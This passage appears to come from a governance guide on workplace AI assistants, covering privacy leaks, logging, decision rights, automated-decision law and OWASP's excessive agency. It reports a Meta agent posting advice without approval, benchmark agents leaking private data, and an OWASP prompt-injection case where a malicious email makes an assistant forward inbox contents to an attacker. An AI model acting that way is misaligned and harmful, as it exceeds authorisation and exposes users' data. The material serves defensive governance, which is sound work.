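A fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot in early 2026 illustrates the difference between minimisation and confidentiality. Copilot answers questions using a customer's own emails and documents. Customers can label an email "Confidential" and set a rule to stop Copilot from processing anything with that label. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code error let Copilot Chat use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft's advisory, CW1226324, is dated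 3 February, and a fix was being rolled out to customers by 10 February.

Microsoft said the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see", according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. The users had written the emails themselves. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this true but beside the point, because the customers' rules covered what Copilot could process, not what its users could read. Both positions are defensible. If Microsoft's account is right, the emails stayed confidential, but Copilot still processed emails that customers had decided it didn't need.

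The fault also shows the weakness of a preventive control that only the supplier can inspect. Office365ITPros describes a test any customer could run, which involved sending an email about an imaginary "Project Bunny", labelling it Confidential and asking Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot Chat declined to disclose the contents, but the fix had already arrived by then. An employer could create its own detective control by planting such an email in every folder and asking about it each week.

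Copilot Chat mentioned that it had found an internal reference to Project Bunny. If the email had been about a named colleague's dismissal, just knowing that it existed would have given an employee sensitive information. Microsoft (2026) has since announced a standard message for content restricted by an organisation's policy, whether the policy covers prompts, retrieved material or external email. A consistent message is easier to understand, but employees may still infer from it that restricted content exists.

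Microsoft's defence is one case of the broader argument that an assistant exposes nothing new if it can read only what its user can read. This argument holds only if the permissions are correct, nobody's privacy depended on documents being hard to find, and several documents together reveal no more than each does alone.

Permissions go wrong in ordinary ways, such as when a team opens a folder to the whole company during a reorganisation and nobody closes it afterwards. Microsoft's Restricted Content Discovery feature lets customers hide chosen SharePoint sites, where companies keep shared documents, from Copilot. There would be less demand for it if customers could rely on their permissions. The employer should hide the affected sites first and then correct the permissions, because hiding a site is quick and corrections take months. The corrections are still necessary because a folder hidden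 from the assistant remains open to every employee who knows where it is.

The employer can also estimate how many documents are overshared. Suppose, for example, that 40,000 documents are open to all staff, and the employer asks the owners of 200 of them, picked at random, whether all staff should have access. If the owners of six say no, the best estimate is that 1,200 documents are overshared, and the true number is probably between about 550 and 2,600. A sample of this size would take only a few days.

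Obscurity is a poor defence against a determined searcher, but it does protect documents from casual discovery. An employee reading one document a minute would need about four months of full-time work to get through 40,000, while an assistant can search them in seconds. Companies already had fast search engines, but an employee using one has to think of searching for redundancies to find a list of planned redundancies. An assistant that matches by meaning may quote that list to an employee who only asked what was changing in her team next year. Introducing an assistant therefore raises the likelihood of such a leak in the register, but not its severity.

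Combining documents can reveal facts that none of them contains. Suppose a team's budget shows five salaries totalling £210,000 in March and, after one person leaves, four totalling £168,000 in April. The person who left earned £42,000. Any colleague could do this subtraction, but few would think to. An assistant might do it when an employee innocently asks why the team's costs fell. Permission checks cannot prevent this because they examine one document at a time, and the employee is allowed to read both. The employer would have to keep the budgets out of the index or round the totals so that the difference no longer gives an exact salary.

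Permissions cover what the assistant may read on a user's behalf, but not what it writes to other people.

### What models pass on

Someone allowed to read a document is not always allowed to forward it. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) applies this distinction to tool calls, requiring each disclosure to suit the recipient and be necessary for the user's task, even when the assistant is authorised to access the information. For example, an assistant may share a postal address to arrange a delivery, but not to ask how a product works. The idea comes from Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity (2004), in which the appropriateness of sharing information depends on the sender, recipient and subject, the type of information, and the conditions under which people share it.

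Language models did poorly in early tests of whether they follow such norms. In an experiment by Mireshghallah and colleagues (2024), which *Loyal Agents* (2026) summarises, GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39 per cent of the time.

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to office work, using 125 cases in which an employee asks an assistant to find information and send it to a superior, a subordinate, a peer, someone in another part of the organisation or an outsider. Each case normally contained four items that the recipient needed and four that the recipient should not see. A second language model simulated the email, calendar and chat systems, and a language-model judge checked what the assistant had sent. Its verdicts matched those of human reviewers 83 to 91 per cent of the time.

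Across nine models, the share of cases with at least one improper disclosure ranged from 15.8 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 per cent for Grok-3. DeepSeek-R1's low figure is less impressive because it also passed on only 53 per cent of the information that recipients needed, compared with 95 per cent for Grok-3. Models leaked more to superiors than to subordinates. When users listed possible sources for the assistant without first removing anything sensitive, GPT-5's violation rate almost doubled.

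Telling GPT-5 to withhold sensitive material modestly reduced leaks, but it also led the model to leave out more of what recipients needed. Without special instructions, it leaked something in 27.8 per cent of cases and conveyed 93 per cent of the needed information. With a general instruction to withhold sensitive material, it leaked in 21.3 per cent of cases and conveyed 81 per cent. When told to consider the roles of sender and recipient, it conveyed 85 per cent and protected privacy about as well.

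The result most relevant to data minimisation is that violations increased steadily, and the assistant conveyed less of what was needed, as Fu and colleagues raised the number of items of each kind from one to twelve. They attribute this to interference between the items. But part of the increase in violations comes from having more sensitive items that could leak. If each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leaking, one item would produce a violation in 5 per cent of cases and twelve items in 46 per cent. In fact, the share of sensitive items that leaked went down as their number grew. Under either explanation, an employer can reduce the risk of a leak by putting fewer sensitive passages in the prompt.

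Newer models still fail such tests. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combined eight models with four frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools) to make 12 agents. Each agent attempted each of 936 tasks five times, using simulated versions of applications such as Gmail, Google Docs and Slack. In one task, an HR employee asked for an update on a job candidate. GPT-6 Astra found a background check in the files and sent details from it to the hiring manager, who did not need them.

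On the first run, the share of tasks in which agents leaked protected information ranged from 32.5 per cent (Claude Opus 5 in the Claude Code framework) to 94.4 per cent (Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework). Every agent completed more than 93 per cent of the tasks, so the lower leak rates did not come from leaving more work unfinished. The framework also affected the results, as Opus 5 leaked in 43.6 per cent of tasks when Guo and colleagues ran it in OpenClaw. An employer therefore has to test its own assistant rather than rely on a published score for its underlying model.

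These percentages do not predict how often an office assistant will leak. Guo and colleagues rewrote the instructions to tempt the agents, for example by asking for a self-contained briefing, and kept only the tasks on which another agent had already leaked. They did not show the agents the privacy rules. However, they excluded borderline items. An item counted as protected only if a language model judged its disclosure inappropriate in each of three roles, including someone who generally thinks privacy worries are overstated. Goel and Gurevych, who ran a similar test in *Capable but Careless* (2026), warn that absolute leakage rates from such stress tests are not estimates of harm to real users, and that views of what is appropriate differ between organisations and cultures.

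The agents were best at protecting data that look sensitive. On average, the 12 agents leaked credit card details 17.1 per cent of the time and US social security numbers 29.4 per cent, but booking details 76.5 per cent and personal preferences 84.7 per cent. Redaction software is also best at catching data that look sensitive, such as card numbers, which have a fixed format, so adding it to a model does little to stop leaks of booking details and preferences.

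Leaks were also concentrated in particular tasks. Over five runs, Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked at least once in 46 per cent of tasks. If its 32.5 per cent chance of a leak had been the same and independent for every run of every task, the figure would have been 86 per cent. Some tasks must therefore have leaked almost every time and others almost never. An employer can use this pattern to find the risky tasks and change them.

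Suppose the leave-request tool in the running example has a form with a notes box, which the employee's manager reads. If the employee has told the assistant about her operation, it may mention the operation there. Guo and colleagues list open-ended fields among the features that encourage leaks, and Fu and colleagues found more violations when the recipient was a superior. An instruction to the model might help a little, but removing the box would prevent this leak completely. If managers need notes, the assistant can show the employee the exact text and wait for her approval before it files the request.

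Bagdasarian and colleagues (2024) built a more general version of this idea, called AirGapAgent, which *Loyal Agents* also describes. It limits an agent to the data relevant to its task, so an outside application that tries to manipulate the agent has little to extract.

### Logs and the privacy of staff

Auditors and privacy officers have different priorities for logging. COSO calls for a full record of uses with significant impact, whereas Barberá recommends keeping logs to a minimum, or anonymising them and restricting access. A complete log of an HR assistant would contain employees' questions about illness, debt, pregnancy and harassment. Employees may stop asking such questions if they think their managers can read the log.

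COSO's advice is easier to follow than it first appears, because the hypothetical assistant needs a full record only for uses with a significant impact, such as payments. Most of its uses, such as answering a question about the taxi policy, do not have a significant impact.

How long to keep each record depends on who will use it. A log entry is useful until the slowest check that relies on it has taken place and somebody has had time to investigate. If HR reviews a sample of answers once a month and needs two weeks to follow up errors, it needs the text for about 45 days. If auditors examine payments once a year and take two months, they need those records for 14 months. On that basis, an illustrative scheme could look like this:

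| Record | What it contains | Kept for |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations | Questions, answers and the identifiers of the documents used | 45 days |
| Payment conversations | The text from request to payment, the tool call, the approval and the model version | 14 months |
| Other tool calls | Time, tool, coded employee number, success or failure | 4 months, for a quarterly review |
| Incidents | Copies of the relevant records | Until the case closes |
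| Monthly totals | Counts without names | Indefinitely |

At 20,000 answers a month, the employer would hold the text of about 30,000 ordinary answers at any time. Keeping them for a year would raise that to 240,000, so a single breach of the log would expose eight times as many answers.

The scheme stores document identifiers because the document system already has the text. If that system keeps old versions, an investigator can look up the version of the policy the assistant used. The log can also record that the leave tool returned a balance without recording the balance itself. Alerts on unusual tool calls may need a few more fields.

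Replacing employee numbers with codes gives limited protection. The employer holds the key, so the entries are still personal data, and "I'm the only payroll clerk in Leeds" identifies its author without any number. Restricting who may search the logs matters more. In the invented organisation, two named people can open conversation text, they must record a reason, and a search by employee needs approval from someone outside that employee's management line. Managers have no access, and the employer does not use the logs to assess performance. The register also needs a row for the risk that, because administrators can search conversations by name, a manager learns that an employee asked about sick pay and the employee suffers for it.

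Logs can also contain text that no user ever saw, such as the intermediate reasoning many models write before they answer. *Personalized Privacy Control in LLMs via Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites Green and colleagues (2025), who found that this reasoning can leak sensitive information even when the final answer seems to comply with the rules. For example, an answer may correctly omit an employee's surgery while the logged reasoning discusses it. The scheme above therefore does not log reasoning for ordinary conversations, but a developer investigating a fault can turn that logging on for a few days.

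Deleting text early can remove evidence the employer later needs. Three months after a trip, an employee may insist that the assistant promised her a refund, and the employer will no longer be able to check. It can reduce this problem by letting staff choose to save an answer with its date and sources. A fraud discovered after two years is harder to deal with. Finance will still have the claim, the receipt and the payment in its own system, but nobody will be able to tell whether the employee's wording or a hidden line in an invoice caused the tool call. An employer that finds this unacceptable can keep payment conversations for longer without doing the same for everyone's questions about sick pay.

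A deletion date works only if it covers every copy. Barberá warns that data may remain in logs, backups and other companies' systems even after a person has asked for it to be deleted. The employer's contract with its model supplier should therefore set a retention period too. Backups also extend the 45-day limit on ordinary conversations. If they last 35 days, a conversation can survive until day 80. The employer can test this by planting a conversation that contains a unique phrase, then searching the logs and backups on day 81, when the phrase should no longer appear.

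## Separating explanation from decision

An assistant that handles little personal data can still do harm with a wrong answer. Suppose an employee's father has had a stroke, and she asks the invented assistant whether she can take carer's leave. Her employer's policy gives five days a year to anyone who looks after a close relative, from the first day of employment. The assistant uses an out-of-date page and tells her she needs a year's service, which she doesn't have, so she never applies.

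HR can't refuse an application it never received, so the employee has no refusal to appeal. If HR counts wrongly refused requests at the end of the year, the count won't include her case. If the employer has a rule that only people decide on leave, nobody has broken it.

### Four roles in a decision

An assistant can explain a rule, recommend an outcome, prepare an action for somebody to approve, or carry the action out. With carer's leave, the roles look like this:

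| Role | What the assistant does | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | Tells an employee what the policy says | Work out whether it covers her and whether to apply |
| Recommend | Tells an HR officer that an application meets the conditions | Accept or reject the recommendation |
| Prepare | Fills in a leave request and shows it to the employee | Approve, correct or discard it |
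| Carry out | Enters the leave in the HR system | Nothing, unless somebody notices a mistake |

An assistant's role can change from task to task, and a single conversation can involve all four roles. The employer therefore has to assign a role for each decision, because one label for the whole product would be wrong most of the time.

Explaining a policy can easily turn into recommending a decision. "What does the policy say about carer's leave?" should get the same answer whoever asks it, but to answer "Am I entitled to carer's leave?" the assistant has to apply the policy to a particular person. In the example, it told the employee the outcome of a decision that HR had not made. Most people who ask about leave want to know about their own case, so an employer is probably wrong to assume that its assistant only explains policy just because the only tool it uses is search.

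It makes more sense for the assistant to treat "yes" and "no" differently than for the employer to forbid it to apply rules to individuals. Under such a ban, the assistant would be little better than the policy page, and the model might not always obey. If the assistant wrongly says that she qualifies, her application goes to HR, where an officer can correct the mistake, but if it wrongly says that she doesn't, she won't apply and HR won't see the mistake. So whenever the answer is no, the assistant should offer her the application form and add that only HR can decide. A wrong yes can still hurt someone who acts on it before HR replies, for instance by booking a train.

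Whether the assistant is preparing an action or carrying it out depends on whose approval it waits for. An employee can approve the dates on her own leave request. But if she types "yes" when the assistant offers to pay her £900 expense claim, she is approving a payment to herself from her employer's money, without the employer's approval. Approval counts only if it comes from a person with the right to make that decision, and the software has to enforce this rule.

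### Who decides, who overrides and who answers

A decision right is the recognised authority to make a particular decision, with responsibility for its outcome. The table lists some of these rights for the invented employer. A real employer's table would also name the people who hold them.

| Decision | Assistant's role | Who decides | Who may override | Who answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
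| What the carer's leave policy means | Explain | HR policy manager | HR director | HR policy manager |
| Whether to apply for carer's leave | Explain | The employee | Nobody | HR policy manager, for the accuracy of what she was told |
| Whether an applicant qualifies | Recommend | HR officer | Head of HR operations, on appeal | Head of HR operations |
| Which days she takes | Prepare | Line manager | Head of department | Line manager |
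| Whether an expense claim is valid | Explain | Line manager | Head of finance operations | Line manager |
| Whether to pay an approved claim | Carry out | Head of finance operations, through rules set in advance | Any finance officer, by stopping the payment | Head of finance operations |
| Whether to discipline someone for absence | None | A manager outside her team | Appeal panel | HR director |
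| What the assistant's standing instructions contain | None | The assistant's owner | Chief operating officer | The assistant's owner |

The decision whether to apply is easy to leave out of such a table because the employee makes it. Including it makes clear that somebody in HR is responsible for the information the employee uses to decide.

An assistant can carry out a decision without having the right to make it. For example, the head of finance operations decides in advance which payments the assistant can make without further review, such as approved claims of up to £500, and is accountable for the consequences of that rule. COSO gives a similar example, in which an AI system that reconciles accounts posts an entry only if its confidence in the match exceeds a tested threshold and no policy exception applies. All other entries go to a person, and several people must approve any change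 to the threshold.

The standing instructions have a row because whoever edits them can change thousands of answers at once. COSO recommends a responsibility matrix for items such as prompts and the documents used in retrieval. A common form, RACI, records who is responsible for a task, who is accountable for it, and whom to consult and inform. COSO also recommends separating the people who configure an AI system from those who approve its outputs. If one finance officer could both raise the £500 limit and approve exceptions to it, she could let through any payment.

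The right to override is of little use if its holder finds out too late or can't see the evidence. A finance officer must be able to stop a payment on the day it leaves. The head of HR operations needs to see the application, the recommendation and the officer's reasons, because an appeal decided on the recommendation alone will probably have the same result.

### When a person acts on a wrong answer

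Employers may argue that the assistant only explains and a person makes the decision. Meta used a version of this argument after an incident in March 2026. The Information reported that an engineer had asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent then posted its answer there without the engineer's approval.

According to Landymore's *Rogue AI Agent Triggers Emergency at Meta*, an article on the news site Futurism, another employee followed the advice, which was wrong. For almost two hours, engineers could access company and user data they had no permission to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It said that nobody had mishandled user data, and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". Meta added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot, and would have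 avoided the problem had they known better or made other checks.

The defence is partly right, since a person, not the agent, changed the access. But posting on the forum was also an action, and it removed the one check in the process, because others could use the analysis before the engineer who had asked for it had read it. Labelling the answer as a bot's was of limited use, because readers still couldn't see which part was wrong. Meta's remark about other checks also points to a missing control. If a change that opens up user data had needed a second engineer's agreement, bad advice from a bot or a colleague would have been less dangerous. This account comes from press reports and a company spokesperson, who did not publish the advice itself, so we can't judge how easily a competent engineer would have spotted the error.

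*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case from Canada's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns who is responsible for bad advice. After his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that customers could claim the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page stating that the airline would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

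Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or in a chatbot's reply. It also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

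The tribunal's award appears to be C$10 too low, because the two fares add up to C$1,640.36 and the tribunal used C$1,630.36. Human decision-makers make mistakes too, but this one is easy to find because the tribunal showed its working. The employee who didn't apply for carer's leave has no similar document to check for mistakes.

The airline remained responsible for the information Moffatt relied on, even though he chose to buy the tickets. The same reasoning seems to apply to an employee who believes her employer's assistant. However, the case was a customer's small claim against a company, and employment law may treat an employee differently. Her loss is also harder to prove than Moffatt's, which was a price difference supported by a screenshot. She may have no copy of the answer, and five days with her father has no clear price.

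A wrong answer is arguably not always a decision by the assistant, since HR handbooks also contain mistakes and nobody would claim that a handbook makes decisions. But this distinction gives the employer little protection. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible without finding that the chatbot had decided anything, and said it would have made no difference if the words had been on an ordinary web page. So it may be true that a person decided, but that doesn't settle who is responsible or whether the employer should have prevented the harm.

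HR has no record of an employee who is discouraged from applying for leave. By contrast, when the assistant promises a refund that the policy no longer allows (POL-01 in the register), the employee files a claim, finance rejects it and the error is discovered. Carer's leave therefore needs its own row. The assistant uses an old page and presents its answer as final, so it could wrongly tell an employee that she has no right to leave, and she would lose the leave without anyone in HR knowing.

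HR can look for these cases in the conversation log. Suppose the assistant gives 60 answers a month saying someone is not entitled to some kind of leave. At five minutes each, an HR officer can check all of them in five hours. If 5 per cent are wrong, she will find three people a month, whom she can invite to apply or give back any holiday they used instead. She has to do this within the log's 45-day limit and under its access rules, and she should use what she reads only to correct wrong answers.

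Counting applications is a weaker check. If the employer normally gets 60 applications for carer's leave a year and gets 50 in the year after introducing the assistant, the difference could easily be chance.

### Relying on an output or redoing the work

Once an employee applies, an HR officer decides, and the assistant may recommend an outcome to her. For business, legal or regulatory matters with a significant impact, COSO suggests "segregating GenAI assistance from authoritative decisioning". The assistant can gather facts and draft a view, but a person with the authority to bind the organisation makes the decision as a separate step. COSO suggests this because people may otherwise rely too much on the output or stop using their professional judgement. It wants the amount of human checking to match the risk.

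A separate approval step doesn't guarantee that the approver thinks independently. Under COSO's guidance on controls over financial reporting, an organisation relies on AI when it depends on the output as part of its evidence that a control works. In COSO's example of reliance, AI matches accounting entries to supporting documents, and a manager approves the posting after looking only at the AI's output. In the contrasting example, the AI suggests matches, but the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all the items or a sample and records the result.

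An HR officer handling a leave request relies on the assistant if she reads "Not eligible: seven months' service" and clicks "Refuse". She redoes the work if she checks the current policy and the employee's start date and reaches her own conclusion. Only by redoing the work would she discover that the policy doesn't require a year's service.

COSO limits this definition to financial reporting, and one part of it works badly for decisions about individuals. It treats redoing a sample of the AI's work as not relying on the AI, although the decisions outside the sample still depend entirely on it. That can be reasonable for a set of accounts, because a sample shows whether the total error is small enough to tolerate. But a person who has been wrongly refused leave is no better off because 98 per cent of decisions were right.

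A sample may also contain none of the errors. Suppose the assistant makes 300 recommendations a month on leave applications and six are wrong. If an officer redoes a random 30, there is about a 53 per cent chance that none of the six is among them and she reports a clean result. Sampling is a good way to estimate the error rate over a year, but it gives each applicant little protection.

Working out every application from the documents protects applicants better than reading recommendations, but it removes most of the reason for having them. If it takes ten minutes per application and reading a recommendation takes two, the monthly workload is 50 hours instead of ten. COSO requires less evidence when the organisation does not rely on the recommendations, which offsets a little of the extra work. If the organisation does rely on them, COSO expects it to explain how it chose any sample, resolve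 exceptions and keep enough evidence to show that the control worked.

COSO also suggests comparing the outputs of independent models. This may catch an error by one model, but two models given the same outdated page will probably give the same wrong answer. Catching that error requires checking the answer against a different source, such as the signed policy document.

### The law on automated decisions about staff

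Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, interpreted this right in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a dispute about credit scores. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what information it held on her and how it had reached her score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

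The CJEU didn't accept this argument, which is close to the claim that an assistant only explains. The German court had found that banks refuse a loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. The CJEU held that producing a score with such a determining role is itself a decision under Article 22. It noted that the GDPR uses "decision" broadly and includes online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

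The court also worried about a gap in protection. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic behind it. The bank would have to, but it generally doesn't know that logic.

An employer should be careful about extending this judgment to its own assistant. Where one organisation runs both the assistant and the HR department, it can't shift responsibility to an outside agency, so the worry about a gap is weaker. But the point about a determining role doesn't obviously require two companies. If HR officers accept nearly every recommendation without looking further, a court could find that the assistant makes the decisions and the officers only process the paperwork. A high rate of agreement alone shouldn't prove this, because careful officers will also agree with recommendations that are nearly always right.

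The carer's leave answer is a harder case under Article 22. No human took part in it and it had a serious effect, but the assistant had no power to refuse leave, and the employee could still apply. In the SCHUFA case, someone with power over the loan acted on the score, whereas here only the employee acted on the output. The judgment doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies in this situation, and an employer would be unwise to rely on either reading.

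If Article 22 applies, it prohibits the decision in principle, even if the person affected never objects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract with that person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the employer must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The limits are tighter for sensitive data such as health data, which questions about carer's leave often include.

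The UK replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in it, which may include decisions where an employer's officers approve recommendations in a few seconds. The Act permits more solely automated decisions than the EU rule, subject to safeguards, but keeps strict limits on those that use sensitive data.

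The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including those meant for decisions about recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the terms of a working relationship. Employers that use these systems must assign competent people to oversee them and must tell affected workers that the systems are in use. An amending law has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027.

California specifies in more detail what the human must do. On 30 September 2026, its governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which covers discipline and dismissal. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system for such a decision. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a human has to corroborate the output, using the data behind it or other information such as personnel files, work products or witness interviews. If the reviewer can't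 corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it.

The employer must also give the employee a separate written notice that the employer relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must include a contact for questions. If the employee asks, the employer must describe the data about her that the system used. The act doesn't define "primarily", and National Law Review expects litigation over it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, but public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages.

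The act takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to that article and National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives 1 January 2027, probably because it treats SB 947 together with a bill on layoffs that starts then. In 2025 the governor vetoed a wider version that would also have covered decisions such as hiring, promotion and job assignments. A wrong answer about carer's leave is neither discipline nor dismissal, so it falls outside the new act.

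It could still lead to a case under the act. National Law Review gives the example of an AI tool that reviews timecards and flags an employee for chronic absence. A human checks her file and finds that she is on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag. But suppose the employee in the invented example took five scattered days off to look after her father without applying, because the assistant had told her that she had no right to carer's leave. Her file would show five unapproved absences and no leave application, which would corroborate the flag, but only because of the assistant's mistake. The reviewer would have to speak to her to find this out. The act allows this kind of corroboration but doesn't require it, though an employer can require it in its own procedure.

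Records matter because the act puts the burden of proof on the employer once somebody shows that it used an automated system in a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the requirements for review and notice. The accountancy firm EY observes in *COSO 2026 and the governance shift in AI-enabled decision-making* that many organisations can control a final output but can't show how they reached it, including the inputs, the model's output, the human review and any exceptions. For a decision about a member of staff, the reviewer should record at the time which documents she opened and what she concluded from them. That note belongs in the case file, because the conversation log won't last long enough.

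### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

All these rules depend on a human reviewer noticing when the system is wrong. Reviewers may miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily. COSO lists this bias as a risk for forecasts, judgements and chat assistants, but gives no figures for how many errors reviewers miss. An employer that depends on human review should therefore measure how often its own reviewers catch errors.

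The approval rate in the log is a poor measure of whether reviewers check the recommendations. In the leave example, 294 of the 300 monthly recommendations are right, so a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent and someone who never read them would approve 100 per cent. The time spent on each case is a little more informative, because nobody can check a start date and a policy in four seconds. But a long time doesn't prove that the reviewer checked the case, since she may have left the page open while she answered the phone.

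HR can measure the officers' detection rate directly by planting wrong recommendations. Suppose it adds 20 invented applications with wrong recommendations to the queue each month for two months, and the officers catch 26 of the 40. The best estimate is 65 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 50 and 78 per cent. At 65 per cent, about two of the six real errors get through each month, or 25 a year. The system has to withdraw the planted cases before they affect anyone's leave or pay, and staff should know in general that such tests take place.

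The test will probably overstate how well reviewers catch mistakes. With 20 planted cases, about 8 per cent of the recommendations in the queue are wrong, compared with 2 per cent normally, and people may pay more attention when they find more mistakes. Planting five a month would be more realistic, but it would take eight months to reach 40.

The employer can use the same method to compare ways of reviewing. It could hide the recommendation until the officer has recorded her own answer, which forces her to redo the work. It could show the start date and the current policy beside the recommendation to make checking easier. It could also ask for a written reason for every refusal, though people may soon start pasting in the assistant's explanation. Each of these may plausibly catch more errors than an "Approve" button alone, but will certainly take more time. To reliably detect an improvement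 from 65 to 85 per cent, the employer would need about 70 planted cases for each design, which is a lot for a small HR team.

A rough estimate can show where extra care is worth the time. Suppose that hiding the recommendation adds eight minutes to each case and raises detection of errors from 65 to 90 per cent. Over all 300 cases, this takes 40 hours a month and catches 1.5 more errors, or about 27 hours per error. If 40 of the recommendations are refusals and these contain four of the six errors, using the slower method only for refusals takes a little over five hours and catches one more error. The employer will wrongly approve a few more applications than if officers used the slower method for every case, but for five days of carer's leave this seems a worthwhile trade-off.

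Requests for approval can also become so frequent that people stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. If the invented assistant asked for confirmation before each of its 50,000 monthly tool calls, each employee would get about 25 requests a month. At ten seconds a request, employees would spend a total of 139 hours a month responding, nearly all of it approving policy searches and lookups of their own leave balances. Suppose that only 2,500 of the calls change anything (1,500 payments and 1,000 leave requests). If the assistant asked only about these, employees would get an average of just over one request a month, and even at 30 seconds each the total would fall to 21 hours.

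It also matters who is asked to check. An employee is the best person to check the dates on her own leave request, because she knows when she wants to be away and will suffer if they are wrong. She knows just as well how much she is owed for a taxi, but she has no reason to object if the payment is too high. A finance officer does, but she handles about 70 payments every working day and has no first-hand knowledge of the taxi ride. She can do little more than compare two numbers, which the payment program does faster. The finance officer should get only the payments where the numbers differ or where somebody has to judge whether the claim makes sense.

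## Excessive agency and its three causes

Limiting what an assistant can do reduces the number of mistakes reviewers have to catch. If the assistant has no tool for changing bank details, it can't change the wrong person's, and nobody in finance has to check for that mistake.

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as a weakness that allows a language model's "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" to cause damaging actions. The root causes it lists are excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy, each of which gives the assistant something its task doesn't require. These causes clarify what "excessive" means, since the definition alone would cover every payment tool, any of which could do damage if the model requested the wrong payment.

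Other publishers include this surplus in their definitions of excessive agency. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the software security testing company Citadelo, describes an agent that can do more than its job needs. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* defines the problem as overly broad permissions, although its remedies also cover actions taken without human approval and tools with too many functions.

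Defining excessive agency as more agency than the task needs is more useful to an employer, because the employer can remove the excess without giving up the task. But a tool with no excess agency can still do harm, so it still needs entries in the register.

### One fault of each kind

Functionality is what a tool offers the model, and permissions are what the tool's account may do in the system behind it. Autonomy is how far the assistant can go before a person or an independent check has to approve. The invented assistant could have a fault of each kind:

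| Cause | Fault | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive functionality | The leave-request tool can also cancel leave, because its developers reused a general function of the HR system. | An employee mentions that she can't take the 14th off after all, and the model cancels her whole fortnight. |
| Excessive permissions | The leave-balance tool signs in to the HR system with an administrator's account. | A programming error in the tool exposes or alters the records of 2,000 people. |
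| Excessive autonomy | The £500 limit on payments without review appears only in the assistant's standing instructions. | The model overlooks the limit and pays a claim for £2,400 that nobody in finance has seen. |

Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse. If a tool has a "cancel" function but its account can only read records, the model can request a cancellation, but the HR system will refuse it. If the tool can only look up a balance but its account can change records, the model cannot request a change, but anyone who steals the account's password can make one. The employer should therefore limit both the tool's functions and the account's permissions.

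These surpluses usually come from convenience. In one of OWASP's examples, a developer who needs an assistant to read documents picks a ready-made extension that can also modify and delete them. In another, a team tries a tool during development, replaces it with a better one and leaves the old one connected. Leftover tools are easy to miss, but the model can still call them.

OWASP also describes an assistant that summarises a person's incoming email through an extension that can both read and send messages. A malicious email causes the model to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. OWASP says any of three changes would have prevented this: an extension that only reads mail, a sign-in that only permits reading, or a requirement that the user press "send" on every message.

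Either of the first two changes prevents the assistant from sending anything, whereas the rule about pressing "send" is weaker because it depends on the user noticing a bad message. If users caught 65 per cent of bad drafts, the detection rate assumed earlier for HR officers, about one in three bad drafts would still go out. Manual sending makes more sense for an assistant whose job includes writing emails.

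### Triggers and mishandled outputs

Excessive agency, as OWASP defines it, allows a malfunctioning model to cause damage, whatever the reason for the malfunction. The model may be weak, or it may hallucinate in response to a harmless but badly written prompt. An attacker may have used prompt injection or taken over an extension or another agent that works with the assistant.

In the leave example, the model might cancel the fortnight because it misunderstood the employee, because a document contained a hidden instruction, or because the supplier's latest update made it worse at reading dates. The employer can deal with all of these by removing the "cancel" function, without knowing which is most common.

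A better model only makes some triggers rarer. Suppose the assistant files 1,000 leave requests a month and wrongly cancels existing leave in one case per 1,000, or 12 times a year. A model that makes a tenth as many mistakes would reduce that to about one a year, while removing the cancellation function would reduce it to zero. Employees who want to cancel leave would then have to use the HR system's own page.

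The surplus belongs in the register's "cause" column alongside the trigger, like the missing conduit around the fibre-optic cable. It is the part of the cause that the employer can do most about.

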